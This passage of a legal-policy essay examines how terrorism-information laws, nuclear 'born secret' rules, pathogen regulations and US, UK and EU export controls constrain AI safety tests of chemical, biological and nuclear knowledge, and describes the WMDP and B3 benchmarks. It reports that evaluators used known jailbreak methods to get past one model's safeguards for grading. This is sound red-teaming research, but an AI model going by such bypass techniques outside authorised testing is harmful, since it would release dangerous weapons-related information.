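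A university researcher who studies AI safety should be able to rely on the academic exception. It is less clear whether a company's release test counts as academic research. But the list of reasonable excuses is not exhaustive, so a company tester can ask the jury to accept safety testing itself as a reasonable excuse.

The leading explanation of this defence is Lord Justice Hughes's 2010 judgment in *R v AY*. The defendant had two manuals and two instructional videos on explosives and said he had collected them to help people in Somalia defend themselves. Prosecutors argued that his purpose was irrelevant. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because an excuse explains why someone has the material. Its examples were a genuine research student writing a thesis on guerrilla warfare and a bomb-disposal expert preparing to teach others to neutralize devices. An AI evaluator who needs an accurate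 answer to judge a chatbot is in a similar position.

Once the defendant produces enough evidence to raise the defense, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The prosecution can show that the explanation is false or that, even if true, it does not make possession reasonable. The jury normally decides whether the defense succeeds, and a judge can withhold it only if no reasonable jury could accept it. In *R v G; R v J* (2009), for example, the House of Lords held that neither a wish to "wind up" prison officers nor mental illness could be a reasonable excuse.

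Hughes accepted that the more dangerous the information, the harder it is to justify having it. A tester could more easily defend a short answer that covers one stage of an attack than a complete manual, especially if the short answer would measure the model just as well. Official authorization would also help, though the court refused to make it a condition of the defense.

The excuse must also apply on the date of the alleged offense. AY said he had given up his plan to use the material by the time he was arrested. Hughes said the jury would then have to consider whether AY still had a reasonable excuse for keeping it. An evaluator who had a good reason to save an output in March could therefore have no reasonable excuse for keeping it in December, if the test is over and nobody needs the file to check the results.

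AY also said that he had downloaded the files in Sweden, where possessing them was lawful. The court did not rule on that part of his defense, but the charge concerned what he possessed in the UK. A file that an American company can lawfully keep in Boston may therefore be illegal to keep on an employee's laptop in London.

The article *(Un)reasonable excuses* calls section 58 broad and vague, and proposes replacing its defense with one based on whether the person had a lawful object. British explosives law already uses that test, and in *R v Copeland* (2020) the Supreme Court accepted that private experimentation could qualify. A similar rule for information would help evaluators by letting them know in advance that testing was permitted, so they would not have to predict whether a jury would find their conduct reasonable.

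An honest evaluator with a written plan and limited access to the files has a strong defense. The remaining uncertainty matters because prosecutors use these laws often. *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026) reports that terrorism prosecutions reached one of their highest levels on record that year. Most involved documents or banned organizations, and conviction rates were consistently high.

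### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

The US government can ordinarily classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a private biologist who discovers something dangerous does not create a government secret. Nuclear physicists have less freedom because Congress created a separate category, called Restricted Data, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The current Act, passed in 1954, kept the category and added weapon design to its definition.

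Restricted Data includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on using that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies or removes it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that the data can come from outside the government and its research. A private person's new idea for a weapon design can therefore be secret from the moment they write it down, which is why people call such information "born secret".

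Passing on Restricted Data is not always a crime under the Act, but it carries up to life in prison if the person intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and up to 10 years if the person only has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data in that way. "Reason to believe" is easier to prove than the intent or knowledge that section 842(p) requires. A tester who published an accurate answer about weapon design would struggle to argue that they had no reason to think a foreign government might benefit.

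The government can also ask a court to stop publication. It did so in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no security clearance and had drawn on public sources and interviews, but the government argued that the article contained Restricted Data. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin issued a temporary order against publication and then a preliminary injunction. He found that the article contained important ideas that were not already public and that publishing them threatened grave and irreparable harm.

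The government dropped the case before a final ruling, after other publications printed similar information while an appeal was pending. *The Progressive* published the article in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

The case matters to testers because a chatbot, like Morland, can combine scattered public facts into something the government considers secret. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that such an output has a "high chance" of creating liability even if every source was public. That seems too strong for criminal liability, since prosecutors would still have to prove the required intent or reason to believe. The precedent is also weak, because it is one trial judge's preliminary decision, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the government can make private ideas secret in this way. An injunction or a government demand to examine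 the model is more likely than prosecution. Princeton CITP notes that federal officials could subpoena a developer to evaluate its model's outputs.

The Department of Energy, not the private tester or the model's developer, decides whether an answer is Restricted Data. It uses detailed guides, many of which are secret. Even if every fact in an answer is available in a library, the combination can be classified. The tester also cannot rely on a former weapons scientist to check the answer, because people with access to Restricted Data are not allowed to confirm whether public information is accurate.

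This last rule creates a problem for grading. A chatbot might produce ten descriptions of a weapon component, only one of them correct. Someone without secret knowledge may not be able to tell which one it is, but an expert who marks it discloses that, so the score sheet could be more sensitive than the chatbot's answers.

The practical solution is for government specialists to do the grading. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, began red teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The NNSA also gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for a safety filter, written at a classification level the company's staff could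 see.

Private testers can still study parts of the problem. Amazon hired a contractor, Nemesys Insights, to test its Nova models on radiological and nuclear risks. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), testers first tried to get the models' help acquiring or using illicit nuclear or radioactive material, as a terrorist or criminal group might, then moved on to standard prompts and uplift studies. Questions about smuggling are less likely to require secret design information, but they can't show whether a model would help a government's weapons scientists.

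### When a test moves into the laboratory

A written test cannot establish whether someone could follow a chatbot's advice successfully, but researchers can test this by asking volunteers to carry out laboratory tasks, some with a model's help and some without. Because the volunteers handle physical material, a separate set of laws applies. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) explains that countries implement the international ban on biological weapons partly through national prohibitions and laboratory oversight.

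In the United States, section 175 makes it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify. The maximum sentence is 10 years, and prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone planned an attack. Researchers running a genuine study would have a research purpose, but they would also need to justify their choice of organism and the amount they kept. A dangerous bacterium would be harder to justify if a harmless one would test the same skill.

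Stricter rules apply to select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as especially dangerous. A laboratory generally has to register before it can possess one, and its staff need government approval. Section 175b makes it a crime to transfer a select agent to someone who the sender knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, lacks the required registration. Some people, including those with serious criminal convictions and most visiting nationals of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism, may not possess these agents at all. An evaluation team therefore cannot recruit volunteers from the general public and give them a select agent, even for good reasons.

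These rules also cover some DNA and RNA that can produce an infectious virus, so ordering only the genetic material does not necessarily avoid them. For variola, the smallpox virus, US law bans unauthorized synthesis and possession even for research, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. As with CSAM, good intentions are not a defense here.

In the UK, anyone who wants to keep or use listed pathogens and toxins must first notify the government, and the police can require security improvements. As in the United States, a laboratory's license or approval does not determine whether researchers may share the written instructions.

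### What the law requires and what testers choose to withhold

Testers are often more cautious with weapons information than the law requires. An American team could lawfully publish many biology questions with expert answers if export control law allowed it. But a malicious reader could learn from them, so the team may publish only the scores or a few harmless examples. The table separates these voluntary choices from the main legal duties.

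| Subject | Main duties in US law | Main duties in UK law | What cautious testers avoid by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives and attack planning | Do not pass on instructions with criminal intent or to someone known to be planning a violent crime | Have a reasonable excuse for collecting, viewing or keeping information useful to terrorists | Writing complete instructions when part of an answer would test the same ability |
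| Biological weapons | The same rule on instructions; do not knowingly assist a weapons effort | The same rule on useful information | Publishing expert answers, or questions that together outline an attack |
| Chemical weapons | The same rules as for biological weapons | The same rule on useful information | Publishing answers that solve a difficult practical step |
| Nuclear weapons | Do not disclose Restricted Data with harmful intent or reason to believe it will cause harm; follow the Department of Energy's decisions on secrecy | The same rule on useful information; separate laws protect some nuclear secrets | Asking for weapon designs outside a government partnership |
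| Laboratory work with pathogens | Have a peaceful purpose; register and get approval for select agents | Notify the government about listed agents; meet security requirements | Using a dangerous organism when a harmless one would test the same skill |

When an American company refuses to show its biology questions to an outside auditor checking its results, it is often making a security decision, and it could agree to show them under strict conditions. But if an answer contains Restricted Data, a confidentiality agreement is not enough, and the auditor needs government authorization to see the answer.

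## Export control: when a question or an answer is controlled technical data

An American tester may need an export license to show a colleague an expert answer about a dangerous pathogen, depending on what the answer covers, whether it is already public, and the colleague's nationality. Two federal departments run separate licensing systems, and one test set can fall under both.

### What the two systems cover

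The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. Both sets of regulations list goods and also restrict information about making or using them.

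The Commerce list includes human, animal and plant pathogens, toxins, some genetic material, and chemicals that can be used to make chemical weapons. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives Nipah virus, the 1918 strain of pandemic influenza and ricin as examples. The main entry covers any quantity and includes weakened strains that the select-agent rules exempt, according to the text in FIU's *ECCN 1C351*. A laboratory that doesn't have to register its samples may therefore still hold something on the export list.

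Most of these entries come from the Australia Group, a forum in which 42 countries and the European Union agree on common lists of chemical and biological items. Testers need to recheck old material when the lists change. In December 2024, for example, BIS gave neosaxitoxin its own line among the toxins (Federal Register, 2024).

The State Department's list covers chemical warfare agents and biological agents modified for military purposes. RPI's *Export Controlled Materials* quotes an older wording about agents modified "for the purpose of increasing their capability to produce casualties". The current list instead names particular agents and kinds of modification. As a rough guide, an answer about growing a natural pathogen is more likely to fall under the EAR, and an answer about making it a better weapon is more likely to fall under ITAR.

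The EAR's term for restricted information is "technology", which means information necessary for activities such as developing, producing or using an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts speech, photographs and diagrams as well as documents. For listed pathogens and toxins, the main technology entry covers development and production, and another covers disposal. Advice on storing a sample safely would usually fall outside both entries.

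ITAR controls "technical data", which includes information required to design, produce or operate a military item. Under the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, recorded technical data is a "defense article", so exporting a file of answers can count in law as exporting arms. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* points out that control of AI training data depends on its content, not its file type. Technical data in a manual therefore remains controlled when a team turns the manual into multiple-choice questions.

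A willful violation of either system carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The government can also impose civil penalties without proving intent. The maximum for each violation is the greater of twice the transaction's value and a fixed sum, which is more than $370,000 under the EAR and more than $1.2 million under ITAR.

### Specific and unpublished information

Most of the biology in a test set is too general for the EAR to restrict. The regulations apply only to information "required" for a listed item, meaning the part "peculiarly responsible" for the features that put the item on the list. Advice on keeping equipment sterile would help someone make a listed toxin, but it would help just as much in any other laboratory, so it doesn't meet that definition. Instructions for purifying that particular toxin could meet it.

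Much practical laboratory skill falls between these examples. Brockmann and Héau (2025) write in *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* that deciding whether controls apply to technology is "often particularly difficult", because officials cannot simply compare an object's specifications with a list. Prompts are usually safer than answers, but a prompt that describes an unpublished step and asks what comes next discloses that step.

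Even specific information falls outside the EAR if it counts as published, meaning the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this includes information available through libraries, open conferences, public websites and subscriptions that anyone can buy. It also includes a manuscript or "computer-readable dataset" sent to a journal's reviewers, if the authors intend the material to become public once the journal accepts it. A team can therefore show a test set to foreign peer reviewers without a license, but only if it intends to make the same material public.

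ITAR has a similar exclusion for information in the "public domain", but it depends on particular channels, such as bookstores, public libraries and certain university research. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* warns that information on an ordinary website may qualify for the EAR's exclusion but not ITAR's. ITAR also excludes general scientific principles.

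These exclusions are poorly suited to safety work. If a team keeps its best answers private so that attackers cannot read them, those answers remain subject to the EAR, but they would no longer be subject to it if the team posted them online for everyone.

The exclusion for fundamental research has the same drawback. It covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, provided they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. They must also intend to publish the results, so if a university team decides to withhold its reference answers, those answers lose the exclusion. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a company's confidential release test generally does not qualify in the first place.

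The exclusion also applies only to information that comes out of the research. A company that supplies controlled information for a university study may still need a license to share it. A team that voluntarily asks the US government to review a paper before publication can keep the exclusion if it then publishes in line with the review.

### Foreign colleagues and licenses

If no exclusion applies, the tester has to consider who will read the information. Releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats like sending it to that person's country. US citizens, permanent residents and some refugees do not count as foreign persons.

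The two systems determine a person's country differently. The EAR uses the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. ITAR counts every country where the person has ever held citizenship, plus any country of permanent residency. A former Chinese citizen who became Canadian is therefore Canadian under the EAR but both Canadian and Chinese under ITAR, and the State Department normally refuses licenses for China.

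A release occurs when the person sees or hears the information. BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* A foreign engineer who has permission to open a folder but never opens it has not received an export, though the company would want records showing that the folder was never opened.

Before December 2023, the EAR required a license to send technology for listed pathogens and toxins to any destination (Federal Register, 2023). BIS no longer requires one for certain biological technologies going to Australia Group countries, so many answers can go to a British or Canadian evaluator without a license. Sharing them with a colleague from Brazil or Singapore, which are not members, would usually require one.

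A license exception called GOV can cover some work with foreign government agencies on biodefense or counterproliferation, but only for the agency's official use, not for an ordinary commercial test. Where GOV doesn't apply, getting an initial license can take a month or more, though BIS can approve repeated transfers to named people over several years.

ITAR requires authorization to share controlled technical data with almost any foreign recipient. It has exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia, but these exclude controlled information about biological agents. The State Department can issue approvals that last several years, so a project may face the longest delay only once. A foreign evaluator who joins midway would still need approval.

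Two further rules depend on weapons use. The first is a catch-all in the EAR, which can require a license even for unlisted technology if the sender knows it will help make chemical or biological weapons. CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All* explains that "knowledge" includes awareness that such use is highly probable, and deliberate ignorance. An honest exchange between graders would not meet this knowledge requirement.

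The other rule forbids US persons from supporting biological weapons work anywhere in the world, including through any service they know "may assist or benefit" it. Bloomfield and colleagues worry that a tester who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen could seem to be helping to design a weapon. They conclude that good-faith testing should not count, which is surely right, but BIS has not confirmed it. This rule treats anyone in the United States as a US person. It therefore covers a Brazilian tester in Boston when she prompts the model herself, even though she counts as a foreign person when a colleague shows her an answer.

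### Encrypted storage abroad

Under both systems, sending or storing encrypted information abroad is not an export if it meets certain conditions. For example, a team may keep unclassified answers on a server in Ireland if it encrypts them end to end with sufficiently strong encryption and gives no third party the means to decrypt them. Under the EAR, the team may not intentionally store them in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. The ITAR version, in eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, also requires the intended recipient to be the sender, a US person in the United States or someone with authorization.

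Access to the encrypted file alone is not an export. But under the EAR, giving a foreign colleague the password requires the same license as giving him the contents if the sender knows he will use it to read them.

This exclusion helps with storage much more than with testing. An ordinary chatbot cannot process an encrypted question, so someone must decrypt the prompt first. A team that lets a foreign cloud provider decrypt it can no longer rely on the exclusion. Many commercial storage services also hold the encryption keys, which violates the exclusion's condition on third parties even if no one opens the files.

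### Four items from a biology test

A textbook question might ask how a toxin harms a cell. The answer is general knowledge that anyone can find in a library or learn in an ordinary university course, so neither system restricts it, even if the toxin is on the Commerce list.

A second question might ask which method researchers used in a published paper on a listed virus. The answer counts as published even if the tester has reworded it or the journal charges for access, as long as anyone can subscribe. If the tester adds an unpublished detail that one of the researchers sent by email, the tester has to classify that detail separately.

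The third item is an unpublished troubleshooting tip in which a retired scientist explains why a step in producing a listed toxin often fails and how to fix it. The fix is almost certainly controlled technology if it is specific to that toxin, but probably isn't if it is a standard technique that works for any protein. A fix that works for the toxin and a few medicines is harder to classify, because technology can be "required" for a listed item even if other products share it.

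The fourth item is a model's answer that combines facts from five public papers into a procedure that none of them contains. Lawyers disagree about whether such a procedure counts as public.

The table shows what a US company would need before showing each item to colleagues in its American office.

| Item | American colleague | Canadian colleague | Brazilian colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook question | No license | No license | No license |
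| Question drawn entirely from a published paper | No license | No license | No license |
| Unpublished tip specific to a toxin on the Commerce list | No license | Usually no license | License, unless an exception applies |
| Unpublished tip about an agent on the State Department's list | No license | License | License |
| Model's answer that combines public sources | No license | Unclear; a license if ITAR applies | Unclear; probably a license if the procedure is new and specific to a listed item |

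A tester who is unsure can ask BIS for a classification or the State Department for a ruling on which system applies. A BIS classification identifies the relevant entry on the list, but a company cannot rely on it as a ruling that the information falls under the EAR. The tester may therefore still not know whether an answer counts as published.

Such requests are also poorly suited to large test sets. Just Security describes classification as hours of expert work, and at two hours per answer, 1,000 answers would occupy one specialist for about a year. Automated help with classification is at an early stage. The clearest example Brockmann and Héau found is a South Korean system that makes an initial classification of items for nuclear reactors.

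### Is a model's answer an export?

Neither system's definition of controlled information depends on who or what wrote it. Just Security concludes that export controls can clearly apply to AI outputs. Tests by the Law Reform Institute, a legal research group, suggest that models already produce controlled information. Working with a former government adviser on ITAR classification, the institute asked straightforward questions of models from four leading American developers. Every model gave information that would likely qualify as technical data in at least one category of military equipment. The questions weren't designed to check whether the information was correct, and the institute withheld the categories for security reasons, so outsiders cannot assess the classifications.

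**Combining public facts** is the hardest problem. Just Security argues that a model can create new information by organizing scattered facts or reasoning beyond them, and that a private reply to one user is not a publication. The second point is correct, but a private reply can still contain only published information, as a letter repeating a library book does. The exclusion for published information should therefore depend on whether the model added anything. A list of facts from five papers should keep it, but a missing step that the model worked out should not. The regulations do not address the case in between, a procedure whose only new feature is the order of its steps.

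It is also unclear who the exporter is. The EAR defines the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item. According to Just Security, this is most plausibly the company that runs the model, at least for models that are not open-weight. Civil liability does not require intent, so the company could be responsible even if a user jailbroke the model. The same problem arises when the company's foreign employees test an internal version with fewer safeguards.

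If an evaluator in London prompts a model on a server in Virginia and gets a controlled answer, information has left the United States, so she has received an export under the ordinary definition. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export, but only if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions therefore do not cover an answer that is itself technology.

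The evaluator may be responsible too, because the EAR requires authorization for any act that causes a release of technology "to yourself or another person". A regulator could argue that a tester who deliberately elicits controlled information releases it to herself, although Just Security says that the foreign user cannot be the exporter because she is the recipient. BIS amended the EAR provision in 2023, apparently without chatbots in mind, and no court seems to have applied it to one. If the tester ran an open-weight model on her own computer in London, no answer would leave the United States, and British law would be the more obvious concern.

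### The Commerce Department's 2026 letters

In June 2026, the Commerce Department treated access to a model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of June 12 that required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not identify every foreign user at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. A second letter on June 26 allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a license. Commerce later withdrew the order.

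Under the first letter, Anthropic's foreign red teamers needed a license to test these models, even on harmless questions. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a particular company. According to S&P Global, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS uses these letters increasingly often. An evaluation can therefore come to require a license with little warning.

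The letter's legal basis was weak. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that users of a hosted model never see its parameters or source code, so it is hard to argue that the company has released the model to them. The EAR also does not treat giving a foreign person a program in machine-readable form as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. That weakens a reply Commerce might have made, that foreign competitors can use a model's answers to train a copy. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

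The essay also mentions law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that each answer might count as technology. The order did not rely on this theory, so the order's withdrawal leaves open whether answers count as technology.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of guidance from either agency on model outputs or safety tests, though the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance & Frequently Asked Questions* has pages on advanced computing and cybersecurity items. In November, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened controls on AI chips and formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted some models' parameters. None of the changes in the November document's summary concerns model outputs.

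### Do the controls make biosecurity tests worse?

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that rules meant to prevent biological weapons may be increasing the risk of such weapons. Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, and companies often have only weeks to test a model before release. A company that needs a license can delay the release, restrict the work to Americans, reduce the testing or risk breaking the law. OpenAI made a similar complaint in October 2025, when it asked the White House for general permission to test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licenses. There is no public sign that the government has granted that permission.

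The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Bloomfield et al. identify no test that a company delayed or abandoned because of export controls. Several of their examples involve Canadian, British or European colleagues, who often need no license under the EAR. The problem is more serious for experts from countries outside the Australia Group and for information under ITAR, where even a close ally's citizen needs approval. Uncertainty may also do harm, since a cautious lawyer might exclude every foreign colleague rather than classify 1,000 answers.

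There is a good case for keeping the controls. A collection of correct, unpublished answers would be useful to a hostile government's weapons scientists, even if an honest team wrote it. Brockmann and Héau explain that countries use export controls to meet their duty under the Biological Weapons Convention not to transfer biological weapons or help others acquire them. The essay *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk* adds that the Commerce Department can restrict dangerous information faster than Congress or the courts can. But the convention also supports the case against the controls, because it commits countries to the fullest possible exchange of information for peaceful purposes.

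Export controls may also encourage testing. A developer may be liable if its public model gives controlled information to foreign users, so it has a reason to find out beforehand what the model will output. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this point and want to preserve the incentive.

They propose official guidance, faster license decisions and a narrow safe harbor for approved organizations. The safe harbor could cover only foreign experts from low-risk countries and require staff screening, records and audits. This seems a reasonable compromise, especially for ITAR, where testers have the fewest alternatives. It would not help much when the expert is Chinese or Russian, but few governments would want it to. Guidance alone could solve the problem with the US-person rule, because the agencies would only have to confirm that honest testing is not weapons work.

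### Transfers under UK and EU law

The UK and EU restrict much of the same information, because both follow the Australia Group's lists. The main laws are the UK's Export Control Order 2008, the EU dual-use rules that the UK kept after Brexit, and EU Regulation 2021/821. Both the UK and EU control intangible transfers, in which information crosses a border without a physical shipment. Emailing a controlled answer abroad is an export, and so is reading it aloud over the telephone. Under the EU regulation, making a file available electronically to someone outside the EU also counts.

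Neither the UK nor the EU has a general deemed-export rule, which is their greatest difference from US law. A British evaluator can usually show the scientist's unpublished tip to a Brazilian colleague in the same London office without an export license, but the transfer may need one if the colleague opens the file during a visit to São Paulo. Both the UK and the EU also have separate rules on assistance to weapons programs, which can apply to help given within their own territory.

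Most transfers between EU member states need no license, though transfers of a few especially sensitive items do. Since Brexit, a transfer from London to Paris is an export and may need a license or fall under a general authorization. According to Brockmann and Héau, small companies often struggle to tell whether a general authorization covers them and apply for individual licenses instead.

Like the EAR, UK and EU law exclude information in the public domain, but their research exclusion is different. It covers basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a practical goal. A test of whether a particular chatbot is safe to release has a practical goal, so it probably does not qualify, even if the company publishes everything. Unlike American law, UK and EU law have no express exclusion for encrypted storage.

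American rules can also apply to information after it leaves the US. If a US company lawfully sends a controlled answer to a laboratory in London, showing it to a Brazilian employee there can be a "deemed reexport" to Brazil. The EAR makes exceptions for some permanent employees, but the laboratory may first have to screen those from outside a group of close allies for substantial contacts with countries under a US arms embargo. A British laboratory may therefore have to consider its employees' nationalities when it handles American answers, even if it would not need to for its own.

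## Building biological, chemical and nuclear test sets within these limits

A team that wants to test what a chatbot knows about weapons must decide how close its questions may come to dangerous facts, whether to write down the answers, and who may see them. One team published thousands of questions about knowledge close to the dangerous facts. Others kept their questions private, wrote no answer key, left the secret part to government specialists, or gave volunteers harmless laboratory tasks. The law required some of these choices, but the teams made most of them out of caution.

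### A public set built from neighboring knowledge

In early 2024, developers tested their models for dangerous knowledge privately and on a few narrow scenarios. Li, Pan and colleagues argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) that this held back outside research on reducing the risk. They released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that cost more than $200,000 to develop. The first version had 4,157 questions, and the version in the conference paper has 3,668.

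A public collection of dangerous facts would help attackers, so Li and colleagues asked about precursors, neighbors and components of those facts. A precursor might be a published line of research that someone would have to master before attempting more dangerous work. In chemistry, questions on one topic can range from harmless to very dangerous, so they wrote questions near the dividing line. In cybersecurity, they asked about separate parts of an attack, favoring parts with few defensive uses.

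This design assumes that a model that knows the neighboring facts probably knows the dangerous ones too. Li and colleagues conclude that a model that scores low on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

The team began screening when it chose topics. For example, the biology questions cover past attacks described in public sources but leave out the release of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Experts then flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team removed it immediately. Most concerns involved biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those subjects. Finally, outside lawyers assessed whether publication would comply with the EAR and ITAR.

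The expert checks were voluntary and probably removed material that an American could lawfully have published. The legal review was meant to ensure compliance. It mattered most for ITAR, because ITAR's public-domain exclusion may not cover an ordinary website.

Li and colleagues kept 122 of the biology questions they had removed from WMDP and used them to test whether the public questions were a good proxy for the hidden ones. Two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on both sets. Scores on both sets also fell together when the researchers removed hazardous knowledge from the models. This is good evidence for the proxy, but it covers only two models, one subject and one question format.

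WMDP's other purpose was "unlearning", or removing knowledge from a model. Li and colleagues trained each model to move its internal activations on hazardous topics toward those of a novice, while a penalty kept its activations on ordinary text close to the original. Yi-34B's biology score fell from 76.3 to 30.9 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 72.9 to 69.0 percent. The method was imprecise, though, and in Zephyr-7B it also removed knowledge of introductory virology. The researchers did not try it on chemistry because they were unsure the safety benefit would justify the loss of useful knowledge.

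Researchers still use WMDP for this purpose. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) used it to compare unlearning methods on two small models, Zephyr-7B and Phi-1.5B. The questions suit this work because they are free and a program can grade them. Inspect Evals' *WMDP* provides ready-made code, so anyone with access to a model can check its published score.

WMDP is less useful for judging the strongest models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 2, both now old, each scored above 70 percent in tests by LayerLens, an evaluation company. Scores for 2026 frontier models are hard to find. Higher scores would add little evidence, since Li and colleagues already treat a high score as inconclusive, and a model may have seen the public answers in training. A model that picks the right letter might still refuse to write out a procedure, so LayerLens goes too far in interpreting high scores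 as a sign of weak safeguards.

### Open questions with no answer key

Frontier Design Group and Nemesys Insights, the contractor that tested Amazon's Nova models, took a different approach with the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3) because they thought sets like WMDP concentrated on sophisticated threats. A small extremist group is more likely than a state to attempt a biological attack, would ask simpler questions and could gain more from a chatbot's help. It would also need help outside biology, such as with choosing a target.

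Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) describe the threat framework in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*. Ten biosecurity experts, with backgrounds that included the FBI and the White House science office, helped divide a bacterial attack into nine categories and 27 elements. They then identified 117 tasks that an attacker might need to complete. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote 2,991 questions about those tasks. The team removed duplicates, questions about terrorism in general and questions that anyone could easily answer without AI, which left 1,361.

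Some contributors to this stage worked at British institutions. A team can usually share questions across borders more easily than expert answers, because most questions reveal little controlled information.

The team next collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts from people who wrote them through a web-based process, from red teaming and from existing test sets (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*). For the red teaming, the team planned to have participants of varying skill play attackers in simulated scenarios. The researchers then removed duplicates, checked quality and tested whether each prompt could reveal uplift over an ordinary search, which left 1,010 prompts, or about one in seven.

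A prompt could pass the uplift test if the information was not online, the question was too complex for a simple search, finding everything would take hours, or a search returned a wrong answer. The test is a sensible way to find out what a model adds, but it favors unpublished answers, which are the most likely to need an export license.

The team avoided part of this problem by supplying no reference answers. It presents this as a way to reduce the information hazard, since someone who stole a copy of B3 would get the questions without the correct answers. But it also helps legally, because the test set contains no expert answers that the team would have to classify under export rules.

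Leaving out the answers also made the team more willing to name dangerous bacteria. Many test sets substitute a harmless species. Ackerman and colleagues object to this because the public literature on a pathogen with a history of weapons use differs from the literature on an ordinary laboratory bacterium. There may be less about handling the pathogen and more about its military past, so a model could know more or less about it than a proxy test suggests. The criticism is reasonable, but they don't report separate results for dangerous and harmless species, so their trial can't show how much the choice matters.

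### The trial run of the bacterial benchmark

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) report the trial in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*. They tested one freely available model and used known methods of bypassing its safeguards to get as many answers as possible to grade. The model refused about 8.1 percent of the prompts. After the researchers removed refusals, duplicates and nonsensical replies, 942 answers remained.

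Fifteen experts each graded between 200 and 400 of these answers. Some were microbiologists, and others specialized in biodefense or in covert operations by terrorists and states. They rated each answer's accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger to the public, and how likely a user would be to accept it. The team discarded any rating that was more than a quarter of the scale away from the answer's median, which changed the medians by less than 2 percent.

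On ten-point scales, the answers averaged 7.32 for accuracy, 4.75 for completeness and 3.43 for danger. The model was therefore usually right but often left out what an attacker would need. Ten percent of the answers scored at least 6 on all three measures, the team's cautious threshold, and 1 percent scored at least 8, its more permissive one. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk and graded it B+ overall at the cautious threshold and A- at the permissive one.

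The grades deserve less weight than the 10 percent figure. They depend partly on a looser measure, which counts an answer if it is either dangerous or both accurate and complete. In the summary, 47.6 percent of answers are above the cautious threshold on this measure, but in the breakdown, more than 75 percent are in each of the nine categories. These figures conflict, because the overall percentage cannot be lower than the percentage in every category. If the breakdown is right, the grade on the looser measure drops from a C to an F, and the B+ drops to roughly a B-.

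Human grading also shifts the legal problem from the test set to the model's outputs. B3 contains no expert answers, but 15 people had to read outputs that may contain controlled information. A team that repeats the test has to consider each grader's nationality, and a British team needs a reasonable excuse for keeping outputs that would help a terrorist. A multiple-choice test avoids most of these problems because a program can grade it by comparing letters.

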